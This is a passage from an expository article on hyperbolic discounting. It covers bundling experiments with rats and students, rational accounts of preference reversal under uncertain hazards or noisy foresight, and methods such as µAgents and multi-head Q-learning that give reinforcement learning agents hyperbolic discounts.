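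Bratman and the philosopher Edward McClennen explain self-control as resolute choice, in which a person sticks to a plan by not reopening the question, at least while she expects temptation to prevail. The children in Mischel's experiments did something like this when they kept their minds off the food. Ainslie compares resolute choice to holding one's breath. It may work against panic or a brief pain, but an addict's craving returns over hours or days and forces her to reconsider. Resolute choice also leaves out the cases that seem to need willpower most, in which, as William James put it in 1890, "both alternatives are steadily held in view". Ainslie adds that McClennen and other philosophers have since moved towards a bargaining account.

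Howard Rachlin, who ran the commitment experiment with Green, thinks that people learn to value whole patterns of behaviour, much as a listener learns to value a symphony more than the sum of its parts. In his view, a former addict abstains because a lapse would spoil the pattern. Ainslie agrees that people choose by categories, but he doubts that distaste for a broken pattern is strong enough to stop them from giving in, since few people would call the temptations they resist distasteful. A pattern with a value of its own could make even an exponential discounter more patient, whereas in Ainslie's theory the extra patience comes entirely from the shape of the discount curve.

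Roy Baumeister and others compare the will to a muscle that tires with use and grows stronger with exercise. *Making Choices Impairs Subsequent Self-Control* (Vohs, Baumeister and colleagues, 2008) extends this idea, proposing that making many choices uses up the resource that self-control needs. Ainslie cites an experiment by Muraven (2006) in which people showed the same loss of self-control when they merely expected an unattractive task later, so they can't have been exhausted. Dewitte, Bruyneel and Geyskens (2009) found that shoppers' self-control tends to improve when they face one similar conflict after another. This is hard to explain if the will tires like a muscle, but it would be expected if each success set a precedent for the next.

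The muscle theory also needs to explain what directs the muscle. A person's strength may hold against cigarettes and fail against cake, and Ainslie asks what keeps the strength from serving the temptation instead. Some economists have built the idea into their models by making the effort of resisting rise with the attraction of the temptation. Ainslie objects that effort depends more on doubt than on attraction. He cites a study by Dar and colleagues (2005) of Orthodox Jews who smoke during the week but never on the Sabbath, and who report that abstaining then takes little effort. They have no decision to make on the Sabbath, although their craving hasn't disappeared for good.

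### Experiments on bundling

The bundling theory predicts that people and animals will be more patient when they choose for a whole series at once. Kirby and Guastello (2001) tested this with students. They used an auction to find the smallest immediate sum that each student preferred to a larger one a week later. The students then faced this choice five times at weekly intervals, and some chose each week while others chose once for all five weeks. According to Ainslie, a much larger proportion waited for the larger sum when they chose once, and the same happened with slices of pizza.

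Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, tested bundling with eight rats, which have no ideals of prudence. One lever delivered sugar water immediately, in amounts that varied between sessions from 25 to 150 microlitres, and the other delivered 150 microlitres after 3 seconds. In the single condition, each press brought one reward. In the bundled condition, each press brought the chosen reward three times in a row, 6 seconds apart, with the same delay each time. The experiment ran for 72 daily sessions, in the order single, bundled, bundled, single, so that a gradual change in the rats' behaviour would not look like an effect of bundling.

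For a rat with k = 0.3 per second, hyperbolic discounting predicts indifference at an immediate reward of about 79 microlitres when each choice determines one reward, and about 93 when it determines three. Exponential discounting predicts no change. The rats chose the delayed reward more often in the bundled condition, mainly when the immediate amount was 50, 75 or 100 microlitres and neither option was an obvious favourite. The difference was clear in the first half of the experiment (p < 0.001) and weaker in the second (p = 0.03). Because bundled presses brought three times as much sugar water, the rats were full after about 19 choices instead of 54. Ainslie and Monterosso therefore repeated the analysis on the early trials of each session to separate the effect of bundling from that of fullness.

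For some time there was little evidence from people. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, found only four bundling experiments, three of which had positive results. In *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?*, Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues (2018) wrote that both earlier studies with people, including one Ainslie had co-written, had flaws serious enough to invalidate their claims.

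Their own experiment involved 230 students at Georgia State University and real payments averaging just over $71. The students chose between sums of $10 to $300 and larger sums 28 days later. Some saw one such pair at a time. Others saw two or three pairs, spaced 35 days apart, and either chose separately for each pair or had to make the same choice for all of them. The experimenters allowed for the students' attitudes to risk, and for the possibility that people discount large sums less steeply than small ones. They report strong support for bundling.

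That last possibility was a weakness of the older experiments, since three rewards of $1,000 are more money than one. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, kept the total constant. They asked 252 people online to choose between an imaginary $500 now and $1,000 later, paid in one, three or nine equal instalments. The delay between instalments was the same as the wait for the first instalment of the $1,000. A computer adjusted this delay until the person was indifferent between the two options. The average delay at that point was 266 days for a single payment, 443 for three instalments and 715 for nine.

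A hyperbolic discounter who would wait 266 days for the single payment should accept about 407 days with three instalments and 653 with nine, so the averages are close to the theory's predictions. An exponential discounter would give 266 days in all three cases. Individuals were much less predictable. The standard deviation of the gap between prediction and answer corresponds to a factor of about eight, and Stein and Madden could conclude only that the formula wasn't wrong on average.

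Most real temptations carry delayed costs rather than delayed rewards. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* reports that bundling increased the weight cigarette smokers gave to later losses more than the weight they gave to later gains.

### The step that is hard to test

In all of these experiments, a single choice was binding because the experimenter then delivered the whole series of rewards. The rats in particular had no need to predict their own future choices. The results therefore support the claim that distant rewards add up, but not the claim that people can bundle without outside help by treating today's choice as evidence of later ones.

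Kirby and Guastello tried to test self-prediction with a third group. These students made a new choice each week, but the experimenters told them that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. They waited more often than the students who received no such suggestion and less often than those who chose once for all five weeks. Stein and Madden note that the effect was significant for pizza but not for money. In Hofmeyr and colleagues (2010), the study that Ainslie co-wrote, students made four choices two weeks apart. The same suggestion made smokers more patient but didn't affect non-smokers, who may already have been using such methods. The suggestion can also act as a hint about which answer the experimenter approves of.

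Thinking about future choices can even have the opposite effect. In *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, Khan and Dhar (2007) offered 80 students a free rental of either a highbrow or a lowbrow film. Of those who knew only about this rental, 57.5 per cent chose a lowbrow film, compared with 80 per cent of those who expected to choose another film the following week. Khan and Dhar argue that people optimistically assume they will choose the worthier option next time, and so feel less guilty about today's choice. In a separate experiment, they found that such predictions were too optimistic.

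These students behaved like an agent that believes it can have the 16.13 in the second table. The result fits Ainslie's theory that people wait only if they treat today's choice as a precedent, but it shows that they don't do so automatically. The theory is also hard to refute, because whether awareness of a series makes people more or less patient, it can explain the result by supposing that they saw a test case or found an exception. A stricter test would measure how much each person thinks today's choice reveals about later ones, change that belief while keeping the rewards the same, and check whether patience changes with it.

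Ainslie and two colleagues tried the conference game for real money with a roomful of recovering addicts, but social pressure influenced the players more than the payoffs did. Ainslie thought a proper version would need thirty or forty people at separate terminals. Asking people directly doesn't help much either, because he finds that they usually can't report using their choices as test cases until a thought experiment brings it out. By 2012 he thought the theory's best support was that it needs fewer assumptions than its rivals. The story of the angel and the smoker supports the theory only for readers who share the intuition that the smoker would light up in both cases.

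## Can a reversal of preference be rational?

A steep early drop in the discount curve can be a sensible response to uncertainty. The switch to a smaller reward, which rules, bundling and commitments are all meant to prevent, can sometimes be sensible too, depending on what the agent is uncertain about.

### When a reward may never come

A promised reward can fall through before its date. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that this happens. If it is a known constant λ per day, the chance that the promise still stands after t days is e^(−λt). An agent that cares only about the expected amount should multiply the reward by this chance, which is exponential discounting with γ = e^(−λ). A γ of 0.9 corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.105 per day. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of a lender, who should charge interest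 in line with the borrower's chance of defaulting.

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considered an agent that knows the hazard is constant but doesn't know how high it is. Suppose a promise has a 0.5 probability of surviving each day if the payer is unreliable and 0.95 if the payer is reliable, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. The promise then has a 72.5 per cent chance of surviving the first day. If it does, the payer is more likely to be reliable, so the promise's chance of surviving the second day is 79.5 per cent. By the eleventh day the chance is almost 95 per cent. The discount curve falls steeply at first and slowly later, although each possible payer alone would produce an exponential curve.

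To get an exact hyperbola, the agent has to consider every possible hazard rate, with low rates more likely than high ones. Its prior, meaning its beliefs before it has any evidence, is the exponential distribution with mean k:

p(λ) = (1/k) · e^(−λ/k)

The name refers to the shape of these beliefs and has nothing to do with exponential discounting. The agent weights each possible survival chance by the probability of the hazard that produces it, and adds them up:

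d(t) = ∫ p(λ) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) · ∫ e^(−λ(t + 1/k)) dλ = (1/k) · 1/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

The integrals run from zero to infinity. The result is the hyperbolic curve, and k is now the average hazard that the agent expects.

Other priors give other curves. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) uses a family of priors whose discount curves include the hyperbola and approach the exponential as the agent becomes certain of the hazard. Uncertainty about the hazard can by itself change which reward an agent prefers. An agent that is certain of a hazard of 0.25 per day prefers 10 units on day 10 to 16 units on day 13. An agent with the prior above, which has a mean of 0.25, prefers the 16 units. It gives the promise a 29 per cent chance of lasting ten days, compared with 8 per cent for the certain agent, because it allows that the hazard may be very low.

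### What the agent should think after ten safe days

Sozou's argument justifies a hyperbolic curve on day 0. The agent would abandon its plan on day 10 only if it applied the same curve again that day, which the argument doesn't justify.

If the promise still stands after ten days, a high hazard has become less plausible. By Bayes' rule, the agent should multiply the probability it gave each hazard by the chance that a promise would have survived ten days at that hazard, e^(−10λ), and rescale the results so that they add up to one. This produces another exponential distribution, with mean

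k/(1 + 10k)

With k = 0.25, the expected hazard falls from 0.25 to 0.071 per day after ten safe days. On day 10 the agent therefore values the 16 units, now three days away, at 16/(1 + 0.071 × 3), or 13.2. The other option is worth 10, so the agent waits, as it planned. The agent that changed its mind in the earlier sections ignored the evidence of those ten days and still used a k of 0.25, so it valued the 16 units at only 9.14.

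This result doesn't depend on the prior. On day 0, the agent's weight for each date is the chance that the promise lasts until then. On day 10 the promise has lasted ten days, so the agent should divide all these chances by the chance it gave on day 0 to the promise lasting that long. Its new weights are proportional to its old ones, which is Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency. An updating agent's hyperbolic curve is fixed to dates, and the agent starts again from the top of the curve only if it forgets what it has learned. Rasmusen argues in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* (2008) that time consistency depends on whether the agent uses relative or objective time, not on the shape of its curve.

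Sozou describes someone who would rather have a cake now than a bottle of wine in a month, but would rather have wine in three months than cake in two. He writes that such a person may appear inconsistent, but the choices maximise expected reward. Suppose the promises have chances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of surviving for zero, one, two and three months, and wine is worth one and a half cakes. Then wine in a month is worth 0.75 cakes, which is less than a cake now. Wine in three months is worth 0.375 cakes, which is more than the 0.333 of a cake in two months. If both promises still stand two months later, the wine has a 3/4 chance of surviving the last month, so it is worth 1.125 cakes and the person still prefers it. The person's preference therefore depends on the delay, but doesn't reverse as time passes. Sozou also shows that the same curve follows from updating the expected hazard, so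 his theory already includes the updating that keeps the agent to its plan.

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, give the same explanation for why many people prefer a smaller payment today to a larger one tomorrow, but prefer the larger one when the payments are 365 and 366 days away. A promise that has lasted a year is unlikely to fail on the next day, and someone who reaches day 365 with the promise intact still has that reason to wait one more day.

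Suppose that on day 10 a new payer takes over the debt, and the agent knows as little about this payer as it did about the first. A k of 0.25 is right again, and the agent should take the 10 units. If the agent didn't expect the change, new information changed its preference. If it did expect the change, it should have valued the 16 units at 2.61 on day 0 instead of 3.76. The 10 units were worth 2.86, so it would have planned from the start to take them. If the hazard changes to a fresh random value every day, the chance of surviving a day is always 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. The agent then discounts exponentially with γ = 0.8 and prefers the 10 units on every day. Fedus and colleagues draw one hazard for each training episode and keep it fixed until the episode ends, so the curve with the original k is right only at the start.

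In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), the economists Dasgupta and Maskin make the stronger claim that Sozou's theory predicts the opposite of a preference reversal described by O'Donoghue and Rabin. In February, most people would rather spend seven hours on their tax return on April 1 than eight hours on April 15, but as April 1 approaches they want to put it off. Under Sozou's theory, Dasgupta and Maskin argue, if Congress hasn't repealed the tax by the end of March, the taxpayer should think repeal less likely than before and be even more determined not to postpone.

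This claim is slightly too strong. A taxpayer who planned properly in February already took into account what she would believe if the tax survived until April, so the ratio between the values she gives the two options doesn't change. The claim holds for someone who plans with a single best guess about the hazard and revises it later. On day 0, with a guess of 0.25 per day, such an agent prefers the 10 units. By day 10 its guess has fallen to 0.071 and it values the 16 units at 12.9, so it switches to the more patient choice. The pigeons switched in the opposite direction, towards impatience.

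### Is the risk large enough?

Hazards also don't easily explain why the measured curves are so steep. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, mortality alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than those observed in people and animals. If a pigeon with k = 1 per second discounted only because of risk, it would have to expect half of all promised meals to disappear within a second. After months of food arriving on schedule, Ainslie and Herrnstein's pigeons should have learned that the risk was negligible, but most of them still took the smaller meal at the end.

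*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that Sozou's theory doesn't include a dislike of waiting itself, so someone who was certain of being paid would not discount at all. The theory therefore fits the finding that present bias for money almost disappears when experimenters make later payments reliable. It doesn't explain why people put off boring work even when they are certain they will still have to do it later. Risks other than death could make the discount curves steeper, but they couldn't produce a preference reversal over time in an agent that updates its beliefs.

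### When a reward may come early

Dasgupta and Maskin show that an agent can have good reason to switch preferences if it is uncertain when a reward will arrive. Their example is a blackbird that can wait beside a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries contain more calories but will probably ripen later. Either crop could ripen before its expected date, and a flock of crows could eat the fruit before the blackbird does.

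Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 units and should ripen on day 10, and the blackberries are worth 16 and should ripen on day 13. Crows pose a constant, known hazard of 0.25 per day. Judged from day 0, each crop has a 5 per cent chance of ripening on any given day before its expected date. The table shows what each crop is worth to the bird if neither has ripened yet.

| Day | Raspberries (10 units) | Blackberries (16 units) |
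|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 3.29 |
| 5 | 3.81 | 4.70 |
| 8 | 6.37 | 6.48 |
| 9 | 7.88 | 7.42 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 8.67 |

The bird first waits for the blackberries, then switches to the raspberries between day 8 and day 9. If neither crop could ripen early, it would prefer the raspberries every day, because the crows would make the extra three days too dangerous.

On day 0, the blackberries are worth waiting for because they have a 65 per cent chance of ripening early. Each day without ripe fruit raises the value of both crops by bringing the expected date closer. But it also removes a day on which the fruit might have ripened early, which is a bigger loss when the fruit is worth more. So when the two crops have the same value, the value of the blackberries is growing more slowly, and the raspberries overtake them. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that the values can cross only once, and only in this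 direction.

Unlike Sozou's agent, this bird changes its choice between the same two rewards as time passes. But the absence of ripe fruit is new information, and the bird's best plan on day 0 already includes switching if the fruit doesn't ripen. The bird would give up nothing to prevent the switch, so by the forestalling test it is not in conflict with itself.

The proof requires that both crops have a reasonable chance of ripening early. If the raspberries alone could ripen early, a day without ripe fruit would count against only them, and the argument would fail. Dasgupta and Maskin extend the proof to many other patterns of uncertainty, including late arrival, but it still needs some assumption of this kind.

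Dasgupta and Maskin suggest how a sensible rule could lead pigeons to bind themselves. In their account, an animal can judge how large a reward is and roughly when it will come, but not the chance of its coming early, so evolution has given it urges that suit typical conditions. Because food never comes early in a laboratory, the urge to switch works against the animal there, and it will do better by choosing one meal and sticking with it. An animal that faces the same situation many times can learn this and block the switch, even though the urge persists.

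This fits several details of the commitment experiments. In the early rounds, when the pigeons had no experience of the unusual conditions, few used the key that blocked a later switch. Most of those that came to use it regularly had previously switched often from the larger meal to the smaller one. Dasgupta and Maskin admit it is puzzling that evolution did not let birds turn off the urge once they had learned it was harmful, and suggest that turning it off may be too difficult physiologically.

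Dasgupta and Maskin's theory explains results that were already known, so the fit is weak evidence. As they propose, a proper test would measure how often food arrives early for different species and check whether reversals are absent in species whose food arrives in other patterns. If they are right, a laboratory pigeon's conflict with itself comes from using a good rule in a setting it doesn't suit.

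An agent may also give up waiting because it learns how long the wait is likely to be. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, mention work by McGuire and Kable on people waiting for a reward. The longer they have waited, the more reason they have to think the reward arrives slowly, so settling for an immediate reward can become sensible. A person may leave a bus stop after forty minutes for this reason, without having become less patient.

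### When the agent can't see the future clearly

Gabaix and Laibson start from an agent that values all dates equally and is certain to receive its rewards, but can't tell exactly how good they will be. For example, a driver sees a distant pothole and thinks it is small. By the time she sees that it is deep, she can't avoid it. An observer who knew the depth all along might conclude that she doesn't care what happens to her in a few seconds.

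In their mathematics, the agent imagines a reward of true value u that is t days away, and its imagination returns a signal s, which equals u plus random error. The error's variance grows in proportion to t, so the agent sees an immediate reward exactly and a distant one dimly. The agent also knows the average value μ of rewards of this kind and how much they vary. A Bayesian agent combines the two, and its best estimate is

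μ + D(t) · (s − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

Here α is the variance that one day of delay adds to the error, divided by the variance of the rewards themselves. As the delay grows, the agent relies less on its signal and more on the average reward. If μ is zero, the average estimate is D(t) · u, so the agent appears to discount hyperbolically, although it doesn't discount future rewards. If the error is the same for every future date and absent for the present, the result is quasi-hyperbolic discounting. An exponential curve requires the variance of the error to grow exponentially with delay, which Gabaix and Laibson consider a heroic assumption.

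With α = 0.25, the average estimates in the choice between 10 and 16 units equal the hyperbolic agent's values, but the agents' signals differ, so they don't all choose alike. If the standard deviation of rewards is 10 units, about 56 per cent of agents on day 0 prefer the 16 units, and about 57 per cent on day 10 prefer the 10 units. Gabaix and Laibson write that all the agents would choose the earlier reward by day 10, but under their own formula for the probability of each choice, only a majority would.

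An observer who knows the true values can therefore predict that agents will tend to switch. The agents can't predict this because they don't know the true values, only that they will see both rewards more clearly on day 10. Committing on day 0 would mean choosing with worse information, so Gabaix and Laibson predict that an agent will never pay to remove an option. It behaves like a naive hyperbolic discounter, which sees no need for commitment because it doesn't expect to change its mind.

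Gabaix and Laibson find support for this in real markets, where few people buy commitment for its own sake, with personal trainers and apps that block websites as the usual exceptions. Many experiments have offered people ways to bind themselves, but most found only a weak taste for commitment and little or no willingness to pay for it. These results could also mean that people discount hyperbolically and don't foresee their own reversals. Noisy foresight also doesn't explain why three of Ainslie's ten pigeons consistently bound themselves when the only benefit was removing the small meal. Gabaix and Laibson don't claim that noisy foresight explains everything, and they expect present bias to exist alongside it.

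Their theory also implies that people should become more patient with more experience or more time to think, which helps to distinguish it from a taste for the present. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova in which people who had to wait an hour before dividing a task between two dates chose more patiently than people who decided at once. Blanchard and Hayden found that monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10 per cent per second in an abstract task on a computer, but hardly at all when the task resembled foraging. It is harder to explain in this way why pigeons still prefer a small immediate meal to a larger, later one after months of eating both, since they have had ample opportunity to learn what each is worth.

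### Planned switches that look like reversals

Some agents switch from waiting to collecting exactly when they planned to. Tannira and Bettencourt describe a reward that grows by one unit per day until the agent collects it, while the agent discounts exponentially at a constant 5 per cent per day. The reward's percentage growth falls as the reward gets larger. The agent should wait as long as this growth exceeds 5 per cent per day, so the best time to collect is day 20.

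On day 5 the agent values waiting to collect 20 units on day 20 at 9.4 and collecting immediately at 5. On day 15 it values waiting at 15.6 and collecting immediately at 15. On both days it plans to collect on day 20, and it does. If it first finds the reward on day 25, it collects immediately.

Tannira and Bettencourt call this a preference reversal, since the agent chooses the larger, later option early on and the smaller, sooner one afterwards. An experimenter who repeatedly offered the agent a choice between collecting now and collecting ten days later would see it wait on day 5 but collect immediately on day 25. But these choices involve different pairs of rewards, 5 or 15 units on day 5 and 25 or 35 units on day 25. The agent's ranking of any two fixed collection dates, such as day 20 and day 30, never changes. Tannira and Bettencourt add that a slowdown in a reward's growth looks exactly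 like an increase in discounting to someone who observes only the choices, so an experimenter who ignores how rewards grow or spoil can mistake either one for the other.

The agent's discount factor can also vary without creating a conflict. In *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026), borrowers learn a new discount factor in each period, which they can't know in advance. Suppose an agent can have 10 units tomorrow or 16 the day after, and its factor for that extra day is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. If it had to decide today, it would choose the 16, which are worth 11.2 on average, valued as of tomorrow. But its best plan is to decide tomorrow and wait only if the factor is 0.9, which is worth 12.2 on average. The agent would therefore lose 1 unit of expected value by committing today to wait.

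Half the time, the agent will take the 10 units after leaning towards the 16. It isn't in conflict, because it already accepts today that the 10 units will be the better choice if its discount factor turns out to be low. The agent in the earlier example, whose γ fell from 0.9 to 0.8, did not accept its later choice in advance and would have given up some reward to prevent it.

The two kinds of agent can be hard to tell apart from outside. Chatterjee and Garrett also consider borrowers who overestimate how often they will be patient. In the extreme case, a borrower is sure he will be patient but never is, so he has the same preferences and beliefs as a naive quasi-hyperbolic discounter. In both models, lenders offer good terms for repaying early, but the borrower ends up repaying late and paying a penalty. Economists who assume that borrowers' preferences conflict conclude that they borrow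 too much and repay too late, whereas Chatterjee and Garrett, who assume consistent preferences, find that the contracts often make people consume too late instead of too early.

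## How is a reinforcement learning agent given a non-exponential discount?

The hyperbolic agent in the earlier examples knew the size and date of every reward, so it could apply its discount curve to each one directly. A reinforcement learning agent usually doesn't have this information and learns from experience, one step at a time. In temporal-difference learning, which is based on the Bellman equation, the agent adds the reward it has just received to γ times its current estimate for the state it has reached, then moves its estimate for the previous state a little towards the result. This rule needs the same multiplier at every step, but a hyperbolic curve's multiplier changes with the delay.

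### What goes wrong over three steps

Suppose an agent passes through states A, B and C in turn, then receives a reward of 12 one step after C. It should discount hyperbolically with k = 1, so rewards one, two and three steps away have weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The simplest idea is to replace γ with the one-step weight, 1/2.

| State | Steps to the reward | Correct hyperbolic value | Value the agent learns |
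|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| A | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

The estimate for C is right, but the estimate for A is only half of what it should be. The agent is discounting exponentially, with γ = 0.5. To learn the correct values, it would have to multiply by 2/3 when it passes a value back from C to B, and by 3/4 from B to A.

In general, the agent can't tell from a state's value which multiplier to use. A state worth 6 might be one step before a reward of 12 or two steps before a reward of 18. One step earlier, the first reward is worth 4 and the second 4.5, so the agent would need to know which one is coming. An exponential agent doesn't need to know, because both are worth 6γ one step earlier. If there were only one reward ahead and the agent knew its size, it could work out the delay from the value. Alexander and Brown proposed a hyperbolic version of temporal-difference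 learning in 2010, but Fedus and colleagues note that it needs two extra parameters to adjust for the size of the rewards.

Zeb Kurth-Nelson and David Redish demonstrated the problem in 2009, in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*. Their simulated agent waited ten time steps for a reward, either in one state lasting all ten or in a chain of ten states lasting one step each. An agent that applied a hyperbolic discount to each change of state discounted the reward hyperbolically in the single state but exponentially over the chain. With k = 1, the reward would have a weight of 1/11 in the single state and 1/1,024 over the chain.

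They write that nobody knows whether people or animals discount more steeply when a wait consists of several parts, and suggest testing this by joining delays together. Read's subadditive discounters do something similar, discounting more over a period when an experimenter divides it up.

### Doing without the one-step update

An agent can avoid the problem if it never computes one state's value from another's. Ko and Huh simulate complete futures from the present state and weight each reward by its delay, so the 12 units at A would count as 3 from the start. They differentiate through the simulation to find how a small change in the present state would alter the discounted total. The agent picks the action with the best combination of immediate reward and effect on the state. This works for any discount curve.

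The method needs a differentiable simulator or a differentiable learned model of the environment, and it averages over many simulated futures because a single one is noisy. Ko and Huh report that it is more accurate and stable than methods that learn values, on control problems with hyperbolic and other non-exponential discounts. An agent that must learn from experience in an unfamiliar environment, without a simulator or such a model, needs a different method.

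### Two discount factors instead of one

Another solution keeps the Bellman update but runs it several times in parallel, each with a different γ, and averages the results. For example, an agent choosing between 10 units on day 10 and 16 units on day 13 could average the values for γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 equally. Each cell gives the value of the 10 units, then the value of the 16 units.

| Day of evaluation | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 | Average of the two |
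|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.01 and 0.002 | 9.04 and 14.04 | 4.53 and 7.02 |
| Day 9 | 5.00 and 1.00 | 9.90 and 15.37 | 7.45 and 8.18 |
| Day 10 | 10.00 and 2.00 | 10.00 and 15.52 | 10.00 and 8.76 |

As with the steep and shallow systems in the section on conflict, neither factor alone ever changes its ranking of the two rewards, but their average does, between day 9 and day 10. On day 0, the short-sighted half of the average gives both rewards almost no value, so the far-sighted half determines the choice. By day 10, the short-sighted half values the 10 units 8 higher than the later reward, while the far-sighted half values the later reward only 5.52 higher, so the average ranks the 10 units first.

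The average weight falls by about 25 per cent over the first step of delay, 17 per cent over the second and 11 per cent over the third. At long delays it falls by about 1 per cent per step, because only the part with γ = 0.99 is left. The fall slows in this way whenever an agent averages the weights from two or more different discount factors. Since the weight doesn't fall by a constant proportion, the proof about exponential curves applies, and some pair of rewards will make the agent reverse its preference.

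The agent can learn a value for each γ separately and then average them. For example, if the rewards ahead are 1, 2 and 4, starting immediately, their value is 3 with γ = 0.5 and 6.90 with γ = 0.99, and the average is 4.95. Averaging the weights first and then applying them to the rewards gives the same result, 1 + 2 × 0.745 + 4 × 0.615 = 4.95. Each of the two values obeys its own Bellman equation, so ordinary temporal-difference learning can find it.

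The agent must keep the two sets of values separate while it learns and average them only when it chooses. Kurth-Nelson and Redish also tested a version with many discount factors and one shared table of values. This version discounted hyperbolically over one long state but exponentially over the chain of ten states. In the two-factor example, sharing the table would amount to multiplying by the average factor, 0.745, at every step. On day 10 the 16 units would then be worth 6.62 instead of 8.76, and the agent would prefer the 10 units on every day.

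### From two factors to a hyperbola

An average of two exponentials is only roughly hyperbolic. An exact hyperbola requires every discount factor between 0 and 1:

∫ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1 + kt), with γ running from 0 to 1

With k = 1, the hyperbolic discount 1/(1 + kt) is the plain average of all exponential discount curves. At a delay of one step, it is the average of all numbers between 0 and 1, which is 1/2. At two steps, it is the average of their squares, which is 1/3. For other values of k, the agent replaces each discount factor γ with γ^k. With k = 0.25, for example, γ = 0.5 becomes about 0.84. A smaller k moves all the factors closer to 1 and makes the agent more patient.

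Fedus and colleagues also use an equivalent form, in which the factors stay as they are and each gets a weight w(γ):

d(t) = ∫ w(γ) · γ^t dγ, where w(γ) = (1/k) · γ^(1/k − 1) for the hyperbola

With k = 0.25 the weight is 4γ³, so the factors above 0.9 carry 34 per cent of the total and those below 0.5 only 6 per cent. These weights are Sozou's beliefs about the hazard rate, rewritten in terms of γ. Other beliefs give other weights and other curves. The hyperbolic value of an action is then the weighted sum of its exponential values:

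Q_hyperbolic(s, a) = ∫ w(γ) · Q_γ(s, a) dγ

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting needs just two terms. The first has a weight of 1 − β and γ = 0, so it counts only the immediate reward. The second is an ordinary exponential value with a weight of β. With β = 0.7 and γ = 0.9, the 16 units three days away are worth 0.7 × 11.66 = 8.16, as in the earlier example.

Some discount curves cannot be written as a mixture of exponentials with positive weights. In such a mixture, the terms that discount most steeply fade first, so the mixture can only become more patient as the delay grows. An agent that counts rewards in the next two steps in full and ignores later ones becomes less patient with delay, so no such mixture can reproduce its curve.

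### Many small agents and one vote

Kurth-Nelson and Redish used the mixture to model how animals learn. Their agent is made up of many smaller ones, called µAgents. Each µAgent has its own γ, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its own table of values. To choose an action, the whole agent adds up the µAgents' value estimates for each action, weighting them equally. Apart from random exploration, which fades during training, it chooses each action with a probability proportional to that action's total. Every µAgent then updates its own values from what happened.

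Each µAgent discounts exponentially, but the whole agent discounted almost exactly hyperbolically, both in the single long state and in the chain of ten states. The results were noisier with ten µAgents, close to a hyperbola with a few dozen, and a nearly perfect fit with 200. This is the simulated agent that passed Mazur's adjusting-delay test in the section on experiments.

The curve depends on the mix of discount factors. When Kurth-Nelson and Redish added more patient µAgents, the whole agent discounted more slowly, and when they added more impatient ones, it discounted faster. Smokers, problem gamblers and drug abusers discount faster than other people, and on this model they might have a different mix. A mix with mostly very small and very large factors would not produce a hyperbola. Researchers can therefore test the model against Mazur's formula, although the test needs a lot of data.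 Kurth-Nelson and Redish point to research on memory, where scientists once described forgetting with a hyperbola and later found that a sum of exponentials fits better.

### Whose choices does each value assume?

Fedus and colleagues built a similar agent in 2019 with a deep neural network. Most of the network is shared and turns the current state, such as the picture on a game screen, into a list of numbers. A small output layer, or head, for each discount factor then uses these numbers to estimate the value of every action. The agent adds up the heads' estimates for each action, using the weights described above, and takes the action with the highest total. The designers choose the weights and discount factors, whereas the µAgents had equal votes and random discount factors.

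The formula for the weighted sum is valid only if all the heads evaluate the same policy, since the value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. Fedus and colleagues derive it for one fixed policy, but say that each head learns by standard Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning whose update assumes that the next action will be the one with the highest value. They don't specify which values determine that action. If each head uses its own, it learns the value of the policy that would be best for its own γ, and the agent follows none of these policies.

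In the two-factor example, suppose the agent can sell its claim to the two rewards on day 0 for 6 units. If each head estimates the value of its own best choice, the head with γ = 0.5 uses the 10 units and the head with γ = 0.99 uses the 16. The average is 7.03, so the agent keeps the claim. But on day 10 it will take the 10 units, which are worth only 4.53 on day 0 by its own discount curve. If both heads instead evaluate what the agent will really do, their average is 4.53, and the agent sells. The estimate of 7.03 is slightly higher than even the value of the agent's best plan, 7.02, because it combines two futures that can't both happen.

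The µAgents of 2009 avoided this mistake because each updated its values from the transitions that the whole agent made. Each µAgent therefore learned, at its own discount rate, the value of the agent's actual behaviour.

### Pathworld

Fedus and colleagues first tried their method in a simple environment called Pathworld, where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path i is i² steps long and has a reward of i at the end, so a reward twice as large takes four times as long to reach. In each test episode, the environment draws a hazard rate from the distribution in Sozou's argument, with a mean of 0.05 per step, and the agent may die on the way. Fedus and colleagues trained the agent without hazard but with hyperbolic discounting, then compared its value estimates with the average reward that an agent facing the hazard would collect.

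That average is i/(1 + 0.05i²). It is 1.67 for path 2, rises to 2.22 for paths 4 and 5, and falls to 1.90 for path 8. The hyperbolic agent's values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best agent with a single discount factor.

An exponential agent with γ = 0.975 still correctly values path 4 most highly, but it puts that value at 2.67 and undervalues the long paths. If only paths 2 and 8 were open, it would value them at 1.81 and 1.58 and choose path 2, although path 8 brings more reward on average.

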